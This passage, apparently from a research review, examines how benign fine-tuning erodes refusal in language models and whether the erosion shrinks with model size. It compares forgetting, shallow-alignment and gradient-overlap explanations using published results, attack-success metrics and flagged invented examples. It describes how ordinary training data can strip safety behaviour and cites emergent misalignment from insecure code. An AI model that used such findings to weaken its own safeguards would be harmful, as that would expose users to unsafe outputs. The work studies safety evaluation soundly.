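Every version of the account so far assumes that some directions are especially important for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared the weight changes from the developer's alignment training, fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and fine-tuning on harmful answers.

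For each change, they found the few directions that account for most of it. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose columns are these main directions for two kinds of training, with k₁ and k₂ columns. The overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely within the space the other covers.

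Every pair overlapped more than random directions would, which is further evidence against the random model. But alignment training and harmful fine-tuning were not the pair with the strongest overlap in any layer of any model, although they should have been if both acted on a dedicated set of safety directions. In the main comparison, mathematics and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most.

Ponkshe and colleagues also kept only the part of an update that lay along the main directions of alignment training and compared its effect with that of an equally large random part. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions from the mathematics update gave an accuracy of 53%, against 50% for a random quarter. For the harmful update, the harmfulness scores were 1.80 and 1.65. The same directions made the model better at mathematics or more harmful, depending on the training data. When the team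 removed these directions from an update that mixed mathematics with some harmful examples, both harmfulness and accuracy fell.

The gradients of harmless and harmful training may overlap simply because both change the parts of the model that respond most to any training. If so, this overlap is a form of the interference that also causes ordinary forgetting, and the drift that Wang and colleagues observed may not be specific to danger.

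However, the result does not refute gradient overlap, because the overlap measure ignores sign. Two updates that move the weights in exactly opposite directions get a perfect overlap of 1, although one would undo the other. Whether mathematics training makes harmful answers more likely depends on the sign of g_b · g_h. The team also looked only for linear subspaces, so refusal could still depend on a more complicated combination of weights.

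### From overlap to size

Guo and colleagues also conclude that the loss of refusal depends on how sensitive the model is in its most sensitive directions and how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them. Each could rise or fall with model size.

Safety erosion would fall with size if larger models kept harmless and harmful tasks more separate. Huang and colleagues found something like this for ordinary skills during pretraining, where gradients from unrelated text were closer to perpendicular in a larger model. Curvature might also matter less in a larger model. If the model fine-tunes in the lazy regime, its output is almost a linear function of its weights, so training can move the weights only along directions that already affect its output on the user's examples. Curvature changes how far the weights move along each direction but adds no new ones. The path could bend into the sensitive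 directions only if those directions already affected the output on some of the user's examples.

The erosion would stay the same across model sizes if refusal always relied on the same general directions that all fine-tuning uses. It could rise with size, because a larger model may generalise more from each example. An update that strengthens its tendency to follow harmless instructions could then also make it more likely to follow harmful ones. The damage depends on the length of the gradients as well as the angle between them, so a smaller cosine would not guarantee less damage. In the fourth-power law, the loss of safety is proportional to γ², so halving γ would cut the loss to a quarter, but the theory does not determine how γ depends on n.

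No published work seems to measure overlap or curvature for benign fine-tuning across several sizes of one model family. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) comes closest, but it studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples, here insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. The paper measures how well gradients link these examples to the harmful answers, using a score (AUC) of 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect link. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the score was 0.604 after training on insecure code and 0.552 in the original model. Based on results from the original models at several sizes, the paper concludes that the link emerges only once a model has become misaligned.

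If benign data behave in the same way, measuring overlap only before fine-tuning would miss much of the overlap. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement during training, at each model size, for both harmful answers and refusals.

Curvature may also be easier to measure than Springer and colleagues suggest. Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impractical, but their theory needs only the product Hg. Researchers can estimate this by computing the gradient at the starting weights and again after a tiny step along that gradient, then comparing the two. Until someone measures overlap and curvature across model sizes, no trend, whether falling, flat or rising, could refute the gradient-overlap explanation.

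## Which patterns across sizes would separate the three explanations?

No single trend separates all three. If safety loss falls as models grow, that counts against the simple version of shallow alignment but fits both forgetting and some forms of gradient overlap. Researchers would need to measure several things in the same models. In their simplest forms, the explanations predict:

| Measurement | Forgetting | Shallow alignment | Gradient overlap |
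|---|---|---|---|
| Safety loss as models grow, at equal gain on the new task | Falls | Roughly flat | Follows the overlap, so it can fall, stay flat or rise |
| Safety loss relative to loss of other unpractised skills | Roughly constant | Grows, because larger models keep other skills better | Depends on the data |
| Share of the damage in the first few tokens | No fixed share | High at every size | No fixed share |
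| Overlap of benign and harmful gradients as models grow | No prediction | No prediction | Rises and falls with safety loss |
| More pretraining tokens per parameter | More safety loss | Little change | More loss if the weights become more sensitive |
| Replaying ordinary text compared with replaying refusals | Each mainly protects the skills it covers, and helps small models most | Refusals help at every size, ordinary text hardly at all | Refusals help; ordinary text helps only if its gradients oppose the harmful ones |

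Most of these entries are inferences from theory or from work on other skills.

### Pretraining, replay and the first tokens

The prediction about pretraining has some support for general knowledge. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

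Random noise has no preferred direction, so the extra damage must come from the weights being more sensitive to change in general. Overlapping gradients would probably also do more damage in a model with more sensitive weights. If longer pretraining increases safety loss, that is evidence against simple shallow alignment, but it doesn't show whether forgetting or overlap is the cause.

In the same work, OLMo-1B, an open model, became worse after instruction tuning once its pretraining had passed 2.5 trillion tokens, while OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion. But those totals are about 2,500 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 430 for the larger, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

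Replaying refusals during fine-tuning should help under all three explanations, so it is more useful to compare it with replaying ordinary text. Bethune and colleagues found that making pretraining text 1% of the fine-tuning mix largely prevents a model from forgetting that text, which contains few refusals of the kind a chat model gives. If the same 1% also preserved refusal, general drift of the weights would be a likely cause of safety erosion. If only replaying refusals preserved refusal, all three explanations would remain possible.

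Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten refusals was enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. However, they added the refusals after fine-tuning, so they tested repair rather than replay, and they did not try ordinary text for comparison.

Kumar and colleagues compared models position by position before and after safety training. Researchers could repeat this comparison before and after fine-tuning to find what share of the damage is in the first tokens. A high share at one size would still be consistent with forgetting. To test causation, researchers could repeat the experiment in which Qi and colleagues held the first five tokens in place, using the same warm-up in every run, and check whether the constraint prevents the same share of the damage at each size.

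### An invented example

Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters loses 40 units of safety during benign fine-tuning. These numbers are invented. If the loss shrinks as a power of model size, with exponent α, a model with 10 billion parameters loses

40 × 10^(−α)

| Explanation | α | Predicted loss at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 0.6 | 10 |
| Random overlap | 1 | 4 |
| Shallow alignment | 0 | 40 |

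The exponent of 0.6 for forgetting is a plausible middle value from the fits by Bethune and colleagues, which range from 0.32 to 0.81 across 12 kinds of text. Over that range, the predicted value falls from 19 to 6 units. If 5 of the original 40 units came from the part of their formula that doesn't shrink with size, the prediction for an exponent of 0.6 would be about 14 units instead of 10.

Random overlap refers to the random-update model from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, with only the number of weights changing. Overlap that depends on the data could produce any value in the table.

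A loss of 40 units would be easy to tell from a loss of 10, but 10 would be much harder to tell from 4. A measured loss of 7 units, give or take 3, would fit both forgetting and random overlap. Testing an even larger model would not necessarily help, because at 100 billion parameters the two predictions are 2.5 and 0.4 units, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 units to about 2.

### Why attack success rate is a poor unit

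ASR counts each answer as either safe or unsafe, although the underlying probabilities change gradually. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed how this kind of scoring can turn a smooth trend across model sizes into an apparent jump. If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1 raises the success rate from 8% to 33% to 100%.

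They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of different sizes. The ability to multiply or add seemed to appear suddenly when an answer had to be entirely correct. When they counted wrong digits in the same answers instead, performance improved gradually with size.

For refusal, a useful quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. Suppose that a unit in the invented example is a fall of 0.1 in the log-odds, and that both models start at 5, which means they answer 0.7% of harmful requests. If the model draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, the results are:

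| Model and explanation | Units lost | Log-odds afterwards | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 1.0 | 26.9% |
| 10 billion, forgetting | 10 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion, random overlap | 4 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| 10 billion, shallow alignment | 40 | 1.0 | 26.9% |

On a test of 330 requests, forgetting and random overlap now differ by about three answers.

The starting point causes a worse problem. Here three models lose exactly the same amount, 4 in log-odds:

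| Log-odds before → after | ASR before → after |
|---|---|
| 7 → 3 | 0.1% → 4.7% |
| 5 → 1 | 0.7% → 26.9% |
| 3 → −1 | 4.7% → 73.1% |

All three models look fairly safe before fine-tuning. If the larger ones began with higher log-odds of refusing, their attack success rate (ASR) would rise less even if fine-tuning did the same damage at every size, so the damage would wrongly appear to shrink as model size increases.

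Many evaluations make the threshold sharper by always choosing the most probable token. A model that slightly prefers refusal then refuses every time, until another small change makes it comply every time. Requests differ in how close they are to that point, which makes the average over a test set change more smoothly but doesn't remove the threshold's effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites sudden safety failures as evidence against gradual, random damage. Such failures are weak evidence on their own, because gradual damage can also look sudden when the score has a threshold.

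The result also depends on how answers are scored. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with ratings from Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers, and in 8,917 of these Llama-Guard rated the answer safe although it contained no recognised refusal phrase. If larger models more often avoid a harmful request without using a stock phrase, the two methods could show different trends with size. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer.

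### Measuring the probability of refusal

The log-probability of a refusal shows changes that a count of refusals misses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined 658 reworded prompts that a model answered without a detectable refusal. The sentence "I can't fulfill that request." had an average log-probability of −24.5 for the original prompts and −8.4 for the reworded ones, so rewording made that refusal about 10 million times more likely. A count of refusals would still record all 658 reworded prompts as non-refusals.

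Log-probabilities also add up across tokens, so researchers can measure how much of the damage occurs at each token position. They can also use log-probabilities to see which replies became more likely as refusals became less likely. Forgetting would make refusals less likely, but there is no particular reason it would favor harmful answers over other replies, such as vague or irrelevant ones. If gradient overlap is the cause, fine-tuning should directly make harmful answers more likely. Tracking the probabilities of refusals and harmful answers at each model size would help separate these two explanations.

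When a model nearly always refuses, the log-probability of refusing is close to zero whatever the margin, so log-odds are more informative. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds of refusal words against all other words at the first token. But a first token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer, and a single phrase misses other ways of refusing. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several refusal phrases. For models that tokenize text differently, it also uses a score adjusted for phrase length.

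These scores are still imperfect substitutes for reading the answers. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), about 88% of one model's refusals used the phrase "I can't", yet the phrase's log-probability ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. Benign fine-tuning could make the scores less reliable by changing the model's style. A model trained on terse answers might start to refuse with a plain "No", which would lower the log-probability of "I can't" even though the model was just as safe. *GradShield* (2026) offers some reassurance, because a score based on the first token tracked ASR closely during fine-tuning of three models, but the training data included harmful examples.

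Evidence from ordinary skills suggests that log-probabilities also give clearer trends across sizes. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on multiple-choice tests. In one test, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with pretraining compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available answers reduced that share to 40%, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Behaviour also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives, so a smooth trend in the probability of refusal doesn't guarantee a predictable trend in safety.

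Some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two knowledge tests began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their random seed could fall into two separate groups, again with a continuous score. One run per size could therefore suggest a trend where there is none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any apparent jump by using a continuous score and separating easy test items from hard ones.

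### Results that decide little

If safety loss falls as models grow, the explanation could be forgetting, random overlap, or any version of gradient overlap in which harmful and harmless gradients separate with size. The larger models could also have learned less of the new task, perhaps because their learning rate was lower.

A flat or rising trend counts against simple forgetting only if the models gained equally from fine-tuning, and larger models often learn more from the same data. For small changes, the loss of safety grows approximately with the square of the distance the weights move. If gain grows in proportion to that distance, a model that learns twice as much loses four times as much safety. A 10-billion-parameter model that would lose 10 units at equal gain could then lose 40, matching a smaller model that also loses 40. Forgetting would then produce a flat trend that could be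 mistaken for a sign of shallow alignment.

Researchers can save each model at many points during fine-tuning and plot its loss of safety against its improvement on the new task, as Ramasesh and colleagues did for forgetting in image networks.

### Why two trends say more than one

Suppose both models in the invented example lose 40 units of safety at equal gain. Shallow alignment predicts this, but so does forgetting if the training was aggressive enough to remove the advantage of size. Measuring general knowledge in the same runs can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the smaller model loses 20 units of knowledge, so its ratio of safety loss to knowledge loss is 2. If the larger model loses only 5, its ratio is 8. Size still reduced the loss of knowledge but not the loss of safety, which favours shallow alignment. If the larger model also loses 20, its ratio is also 2, and forgetting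 under harsh training is a good explanation.

Both losses need to be measured in comparable units. Guo and colleagues compare a large rise in ASR with a much smaller fall in accuracy on science questions, but the two scores have different thresholds. Comparing the log-probabilities of refusals and of correct answers would be fairer.

A second trend can be useful even when it doesn't favour either explanation by itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety loss has an 80% chance of falling with size if forgetting is the cause and a 50% chance if gradient overlap is. A fall then multiplies the odds in favour of forgetting by only 1.6. Suppose also that measured overlap has a 50% chance of falling with size under either explanation. Seeing it fall would, by itself, leave the odds unchanged.

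But under gradient overlap the two trends should go together. If there is a 90% chance that they match, while under forgetting they are independent, the combined results change the odds in favour of forgetting as follows:

| | Overlap falls | Overlap does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Safety loss falls | 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.9 | 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 |
| Safety loss does not fall | 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 | 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.2 |

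If safety loss falls as model size increases but overlap does not, the combined result multiplies the odds by 8, far more than either result could alone. If both fall, the evidence barely favours either explanation.

Researchers can also vary the overlap deliberately at each size. Guo and colleagues did this at one size by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on these raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so lower overlap reduced the damage but left most of it. If low-overlap examples did less damage in larger models while random examples did as much as in smaller ones, overlap would be causing a growing share of the damage.

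## How much safety do models of different sizes lose after benign fine-tuning?

No published study seems to have measured refusal before and after benign fine-tuning at three or more sizes of one model family, although that trend would help most in choosing between the explanations. The few existing comparisons, mostly between two sizes, have conflicting results. In some of them, which size loses more safety depends on the unit used to express the loss.

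### Three models trained on Dolly

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compares models of up to 32 billion parameters. It mainly examines which weights a model needs to produce harmful answers, and it uses Dolly training as one way to weaken refusal. The researchers trained three models with LoRA and scored their answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge. Scores range from 0 to 1 and reflect both whether the model complied and how specific its answer was.

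| Model | Harmfulness score after Dolly |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 ± 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 ± 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 ± 0.026 |

Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. The larger one scored 0.020 higher, which is less than the margin of error on its own score, so more than doubling the number of parameters made no detectable difference. The Llama model scored highest, but it comes from a different company with different safety training, so its smaller size is only one possible reason.

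These scores measure the models' safety after fine-tuning, not how much they lost. The paper presents the scores before fine-tuning in a chart, so readers can't calculate the exact losses. The gap between the two Qwen models is small enough that their starting scores could change which one lost more safety. If the 32-billion-parameter model had also started 0.02 higher than the other, both would have lost the same amount, but if it had started 0.02 lower, it would have lost 0.04 more.

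### The same safety training at two sizes

Released chat models are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how they taught each size to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They started from the base versions of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion). They trained each model on a mix of 52,000 ordinary conversations and about 7,700 harmful requests paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to them. Then they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or Samsum and used a moderation model to find unsafe answers to harmful requests.

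The first two columns of figures below come from their results, and the other two follow from them by calculation:

| Model and task | Unsafe answers, before → after | Rise in points | Fall in log-odds of a safe answer | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.3% → 32.3% | 29.0 | 2.6 | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 9.0% → 38.0% | 29.0 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B, Samsum | 3.3% → 29.7% | 26.3 | 2.5 | 43% |
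| Llama-2-13B, Samsum | 9.0% → 53.3% | 44.3 | 2.4 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 20.7% → 65.7% | 45.0 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 8.3% → 63.0% | 54.7 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Samsum | 20.7% → 71.7% | 51.0 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Samsum | 8.3% → 52.3% | 44.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

In percentage points, the larger Llama model lost as much safety as the smaller one after fine-tuning on Alpaca and far more after fine-tuning on Samsum. In log-odds, it lost less on Alpaca and about the same on Samsum, because it had started out less safe. The larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one on Alpaca by both measures. On Samsum, it lost fewer percentage points but slightly more in log-odds.

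The last column uses a second version of each model, which Hsiung and colleagues trained without any safety data. In Llama-2-7B, the safety data had cut unsafe answers from 63.3% to 3.3%, a difference of 60 points. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 55.3% in the version without safety data and 32.3% in the safety-trained version, so 23 of the 60 points, or 38%, were left. The second version is needed because fine-tuning can change how a model answers harmful requests even if the model never learned to refuse them. For example, fine-tuning on Samsum raised the rate from 71% to 85% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama without safety data, so some of the 44-point rise in the safety-trained version may not have come from losing its safety training. Measured by the share of the original difference that was left, the larger model kept more of its protection in three of the four comparisons.

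These pairs also allow a rough test of whether forgetting explains the loss. The exponent of 0.6 from the fits by Bethune and colleagues implies that the 13-billion-parameter Llama should lose about 69% as much as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and the larger Gemma about 41% as much as the smaller. The Llama results on Alpaca match this almost exactly, with log-odds falling by 1.8 for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller. But the two Llama models lost nearly the same amount on Samsum, and the larger Gemma lost more than the smaller on both tasks.

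Three of the four results therefore count against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation. Unequal learning is unlikely to explain the two Samsum results, since the larger and smaller models in each family wrote summaries of similar quality. But the evidence is weak, because the exponent comes from ordinary text instead of refusals and each figure appears to come from a single run. Both Llama sizes were also trained at the same learning rate, which may have disrupted the larger one more.

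### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied the choice of safety data. They ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the user's data, then repeated the safety training with only the most similar or the least similar examples. At every model size, and in all 16 comparisons on Alpaca and Samsum, the model trained on the least similar examples gave fewer unsafe answers after fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the rate of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.7% with the most similar examples and 39.7% with the least similar. For Llama-2-13B, the rates were 52.8% and 48.7%.

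Some of these gaps existed before fine-tuning. Llama-2-13B started at 16.7% with the similar examples and 10.3% with the dissimilar ones, so safety training had worked less well with the similar examples. The two versions of Llama-2-7B started within half a point of each other, so their later gaps of 3 to 7 points are better evidence. The two sets of 5,000 must share more than 2,000 examples, because Hsiung and colleagues had only about 7,700 to choose from. This overlap may make the effect look smaller than it is.

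The amount of safety data made a bigger difference than model size. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate in Llama-2-7B was 32.3% with the full set of safety data and 56.3% with only 1,000 random safety examples. With the full set, the rate in the 13B model was 38.0%. If a developer gives its larger models even moderately more safety data, that alone could produce a trend that looks like an effect of size.

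### Losing more safety but ending up safer

A larger model can lose more safety than a smaller one and still be the safer of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning has these effects:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before | 10% | 2% |
| Unsafe answers after | 25% | 20% |
| Rise in points | 15 | 18 |
| Rate after as a multiple of rate before | 2.5 | 10 |
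| Fall in log-odds of a safe answer | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The large model lost more safety by all three measures of change, but it still answers fewer harmful requests than the small one after fine-tuning (200 out of 1,000, compared with 250).

A company choosing a model to fine-tune should look at the final rates, and would choose the large model. A researcher testing the three explanations needs to know how much safety each model lost, because someone who had only the final rates might conclude that size protects a model from safety erosion, although the large model lost more.

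After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the larger Gemma model lost 55 points of safety and the smaller one lost 45, but the larger one still ended slightly safer, at 63.0% compared with 65.7%. That gap is small enough to be chance.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Size is harder to define for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Phi-3.5-MoE, for example, has 42 billion parameters but uses only about 7 billion for each token.

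Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, fine-tuned three dense models and three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They tested each model on 300 harmful requests before and after. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 8.6 points in the dense models and 5.4 points in the others:

| Dense model | Rise in points | Mixture-of-experts model | Rise in points |
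|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-4B | 5.8 | Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.7 | Qwen1.5-MoE | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | Mixtral-8x7B | 14.2 |

Mixtral got worse than any other model, which the averages don't show. Mistral-7B had already answered 76% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so it had little safety left to lose. The Qwen models come from different generations, and the Phi pair, though the best match, also mixes two versions. The Phi mixture-of-experts model is about ten times as large as the dense one by total parameters, but less than twice as large by active parameters. Whether the result suggests that larger models lose less safety therefore depends on which parameter count is used to measure size.

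Yan and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models handle mathematics and safety in separate experts. They found neurons that were often active for both mathematics problems and harmful requests in every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B, but found none in 83% of the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. If that separation is real, gradients from harmless mathematics data should overlap less with gradients from harmful data. But a model with many more neurons would also have less overlap by chance, and the team did not fine-tune Qwen3-30B-A3B.

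### Other pairs and the missing sweep

Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide two more pairs. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using LoRA. For each model and task, they tried several settings and up to five passes over the data, and reported the version with the best accuracy on the new task. Two of the tasks asked for full written answers, which makes the safety results easier to trust:

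| Model | Unsafe answers before | After school mathematics | After science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Both Llama models lost 1.8 points of safety after fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on science, the smaller one became slightly less safe and the larger one slightly safer. Both models' accuracy improved by similar amounts, 26 and 23 points on mathematics and 29 and 26 on science, so this is nearly a comparison at equal gain. But safety changed so little that there was hardly any erosion to compare. The Qwen3 pair is even less informative about erosion, because the smaller model started out answering more than a quarter of the unsafe prompts and became much safer.

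A third task, yes-or-no questions about short texts, produced a larger gap. Unsafe answers rose by 7.8 points in the smaller Llama model and 2.7 in the larger one. However, the smaller model also improved more on the task itself, by 45 points compared with 19. Training on such short answers also made some models reply incoherently to the safety prompts, so this result is hard to interpret.

Other comparisons within a model family are also mixed. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-2-13B usually lost more safety than Llama-2-7B after training on 100 harmless examples. Joshi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B lost less safety than Qwen2.5-7B on a refusal test but more on a test of resistance to disguised requests. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmless data can also weaken the safety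 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, but its results don't establish a trend with size.

Wang and colleagues came closest to a full sweep of model sizes. They found that the average attack success rate after fine-tuning fell as Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. This is the strongest sign so far that larger models lose less safety, but without the attack success rates before fine-tuning, the larger models may simply have been safer to begin with. A proper sweep is possible because Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma all come in several sizes.

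### What else changes with size

Even a full sweep would need careful design, because several other things tend to change along with the number of parameters.

The learning rate is the most obvious factor that can distort a comparison of model sizes, whether all models share one rate or each has its own. Hsiung and colleagues used the same rate for both Llama sizes, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) set a separate rate for each model using common rules of thumb. Differences in learning rate also make results from different studies difficult to combine. The Dolly experiment with the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is 25 times the rate Fraser and colleagues used for their own LoRA training on the same data.

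LoRA adds another complication. For a square weight matrix with d rows and d columns, full fine-tuning changes d² numbers, while LoRA at rank r trains 2rd. The share that LoRA trains is therefore

2rd / d² = 2r / d

At rank 16, LoRA trains 0.78% as many numbers as a d × d weight matrix contains when d is 4,096, and 0.39% when d is 8,192. The wider matrix therefore gets twice as many trained numbers but half the share. If the wider model loses less safety, the cause might be LoRA's tighter limits rather than the model's size.

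Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, measured how forgetting depends on the number of parameters that LoRA trains. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranks from 8 to 256, and two kinds of new data: instructions from a collection called OpenOrca, and 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting, F, was how poorly the fine-tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text matched those of the original model. With P trained parameters and N training steps, the results fit

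F = C − k[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

where all the other letters are positive constants. As P or N grows, the part in square brackets shrinks and forgetting rises towards the ceiling C.

Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and this simpler relationship explained most of the variation. Each 0.1 reduction in that loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 more on the news articles, almost regardless of rank. Training more parameters therefore increased forgetting mostly because the model learned the new data better. Kalajdzievski suggests that this also explains why Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models. But Kalajdzievski's runs all used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they show how forgetting changes with the number of parameters trained, not with model size.

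The law also describes Wikipedia text, and it may not hold for refusal. Kalajdzievski read the answers to 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 32. At rank 8, which caused the least forgetting, the model trained on news refused 24, a quarter fewer, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16, half as many. OpenOrca reduced refusals more, while the news articles reduced performance on a reasoning test more, so no single measure of forgetting captured both.

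How much safety a model loses also depends on how safe it was to begin with. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that those that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. Insecure code is not benign data, but part of this pattern could appear with any data because safety loss is the difference between the scores before and after fine-tuning. A model that scores unusually well before fine-tuning by luck will seem to lose more safety afterward.

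Larger models aren't always safer before fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. When the models answered directly, the share of harmful answers fell with size, from 10.8% to 9.8% and 7.6%. When they reasoned step by step first, the shares were 22.9%, 15.7% and 23.1%. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, where the models had identical safety data, the larger model started out less safe in the Llama family but safer in the Gemma family.

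Finally, some judges give higher scores to more skillful answers. StrongREJECT, for example, gives a low score to an answer that complies but says nothing specific. Suppose a small and a large model both comply with 30% of harmful requests, and their compliant answers score 0.5 and 0.8 on average. Their overall scores would be 0.15 and 0.24, although they refuse equally often. In the Dolly experiment, a 10% difference in specificity would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two Qwen models.

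Fraser and colleagues saw a similar difference between complying and causing harm. After training on Dolly, both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B complied with more unsafe requests. Mistral's answers to requests for hate speech also became more toxic on average, but the toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less. The models come from different companies, so size may not explain this difference. But the results do show that measuring compliance and measuring content can give different estimates of how much damage fine-tuning has done.

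### How reliable are the measurements?

The measured safety gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B can change a lot with the choice of test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the 4B model's rate of unsafe answers before any fine-tuning was 20 percentage points higher than the 8B model's. Yan and colleagues found a gap of 1 point when the models answered directly and 7 points when they reasoned first. The two teams used different requests, different ways of judging the answers, and possibly different releases of the models, so a starting rate from one study cannot be meaningfully compared with a final rate from the other.

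The choice of test can determine whether a model seems safer after fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on one collection, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

They also compared two automatic judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance, on models trained on Alpaca. The judges' scores agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling and compliance generally rising between the first and fifth pass over the data. The choice of judge could therefore create or hide a trend with model size.

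The measured loss of safety also depends on the length of training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then declined. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting rates, but Llama-3.2-1B was not. So the larger models might look more robust after five passes even if the sizes look alike after one. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery in Llama-3.2-1B or Mistral-7B, where harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high for all five passes.

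Some of the variation is due to chance. Many models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7 and got different results each time. The results varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The measured gap between two models can therefore depend on the temperature used in testing, not only on how they were trained.

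The random seed used in fine-tuning adds more noise. Fraser and colleagues found a spread from 73% to 82% across five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With one run at each size, the difference between two models would then have a standard error of about 5.5 points, as large as the final gap Hsiung and colleagues found between the two Llama models after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Five runs at each size would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points, just enough to detect a gap of 5 points.

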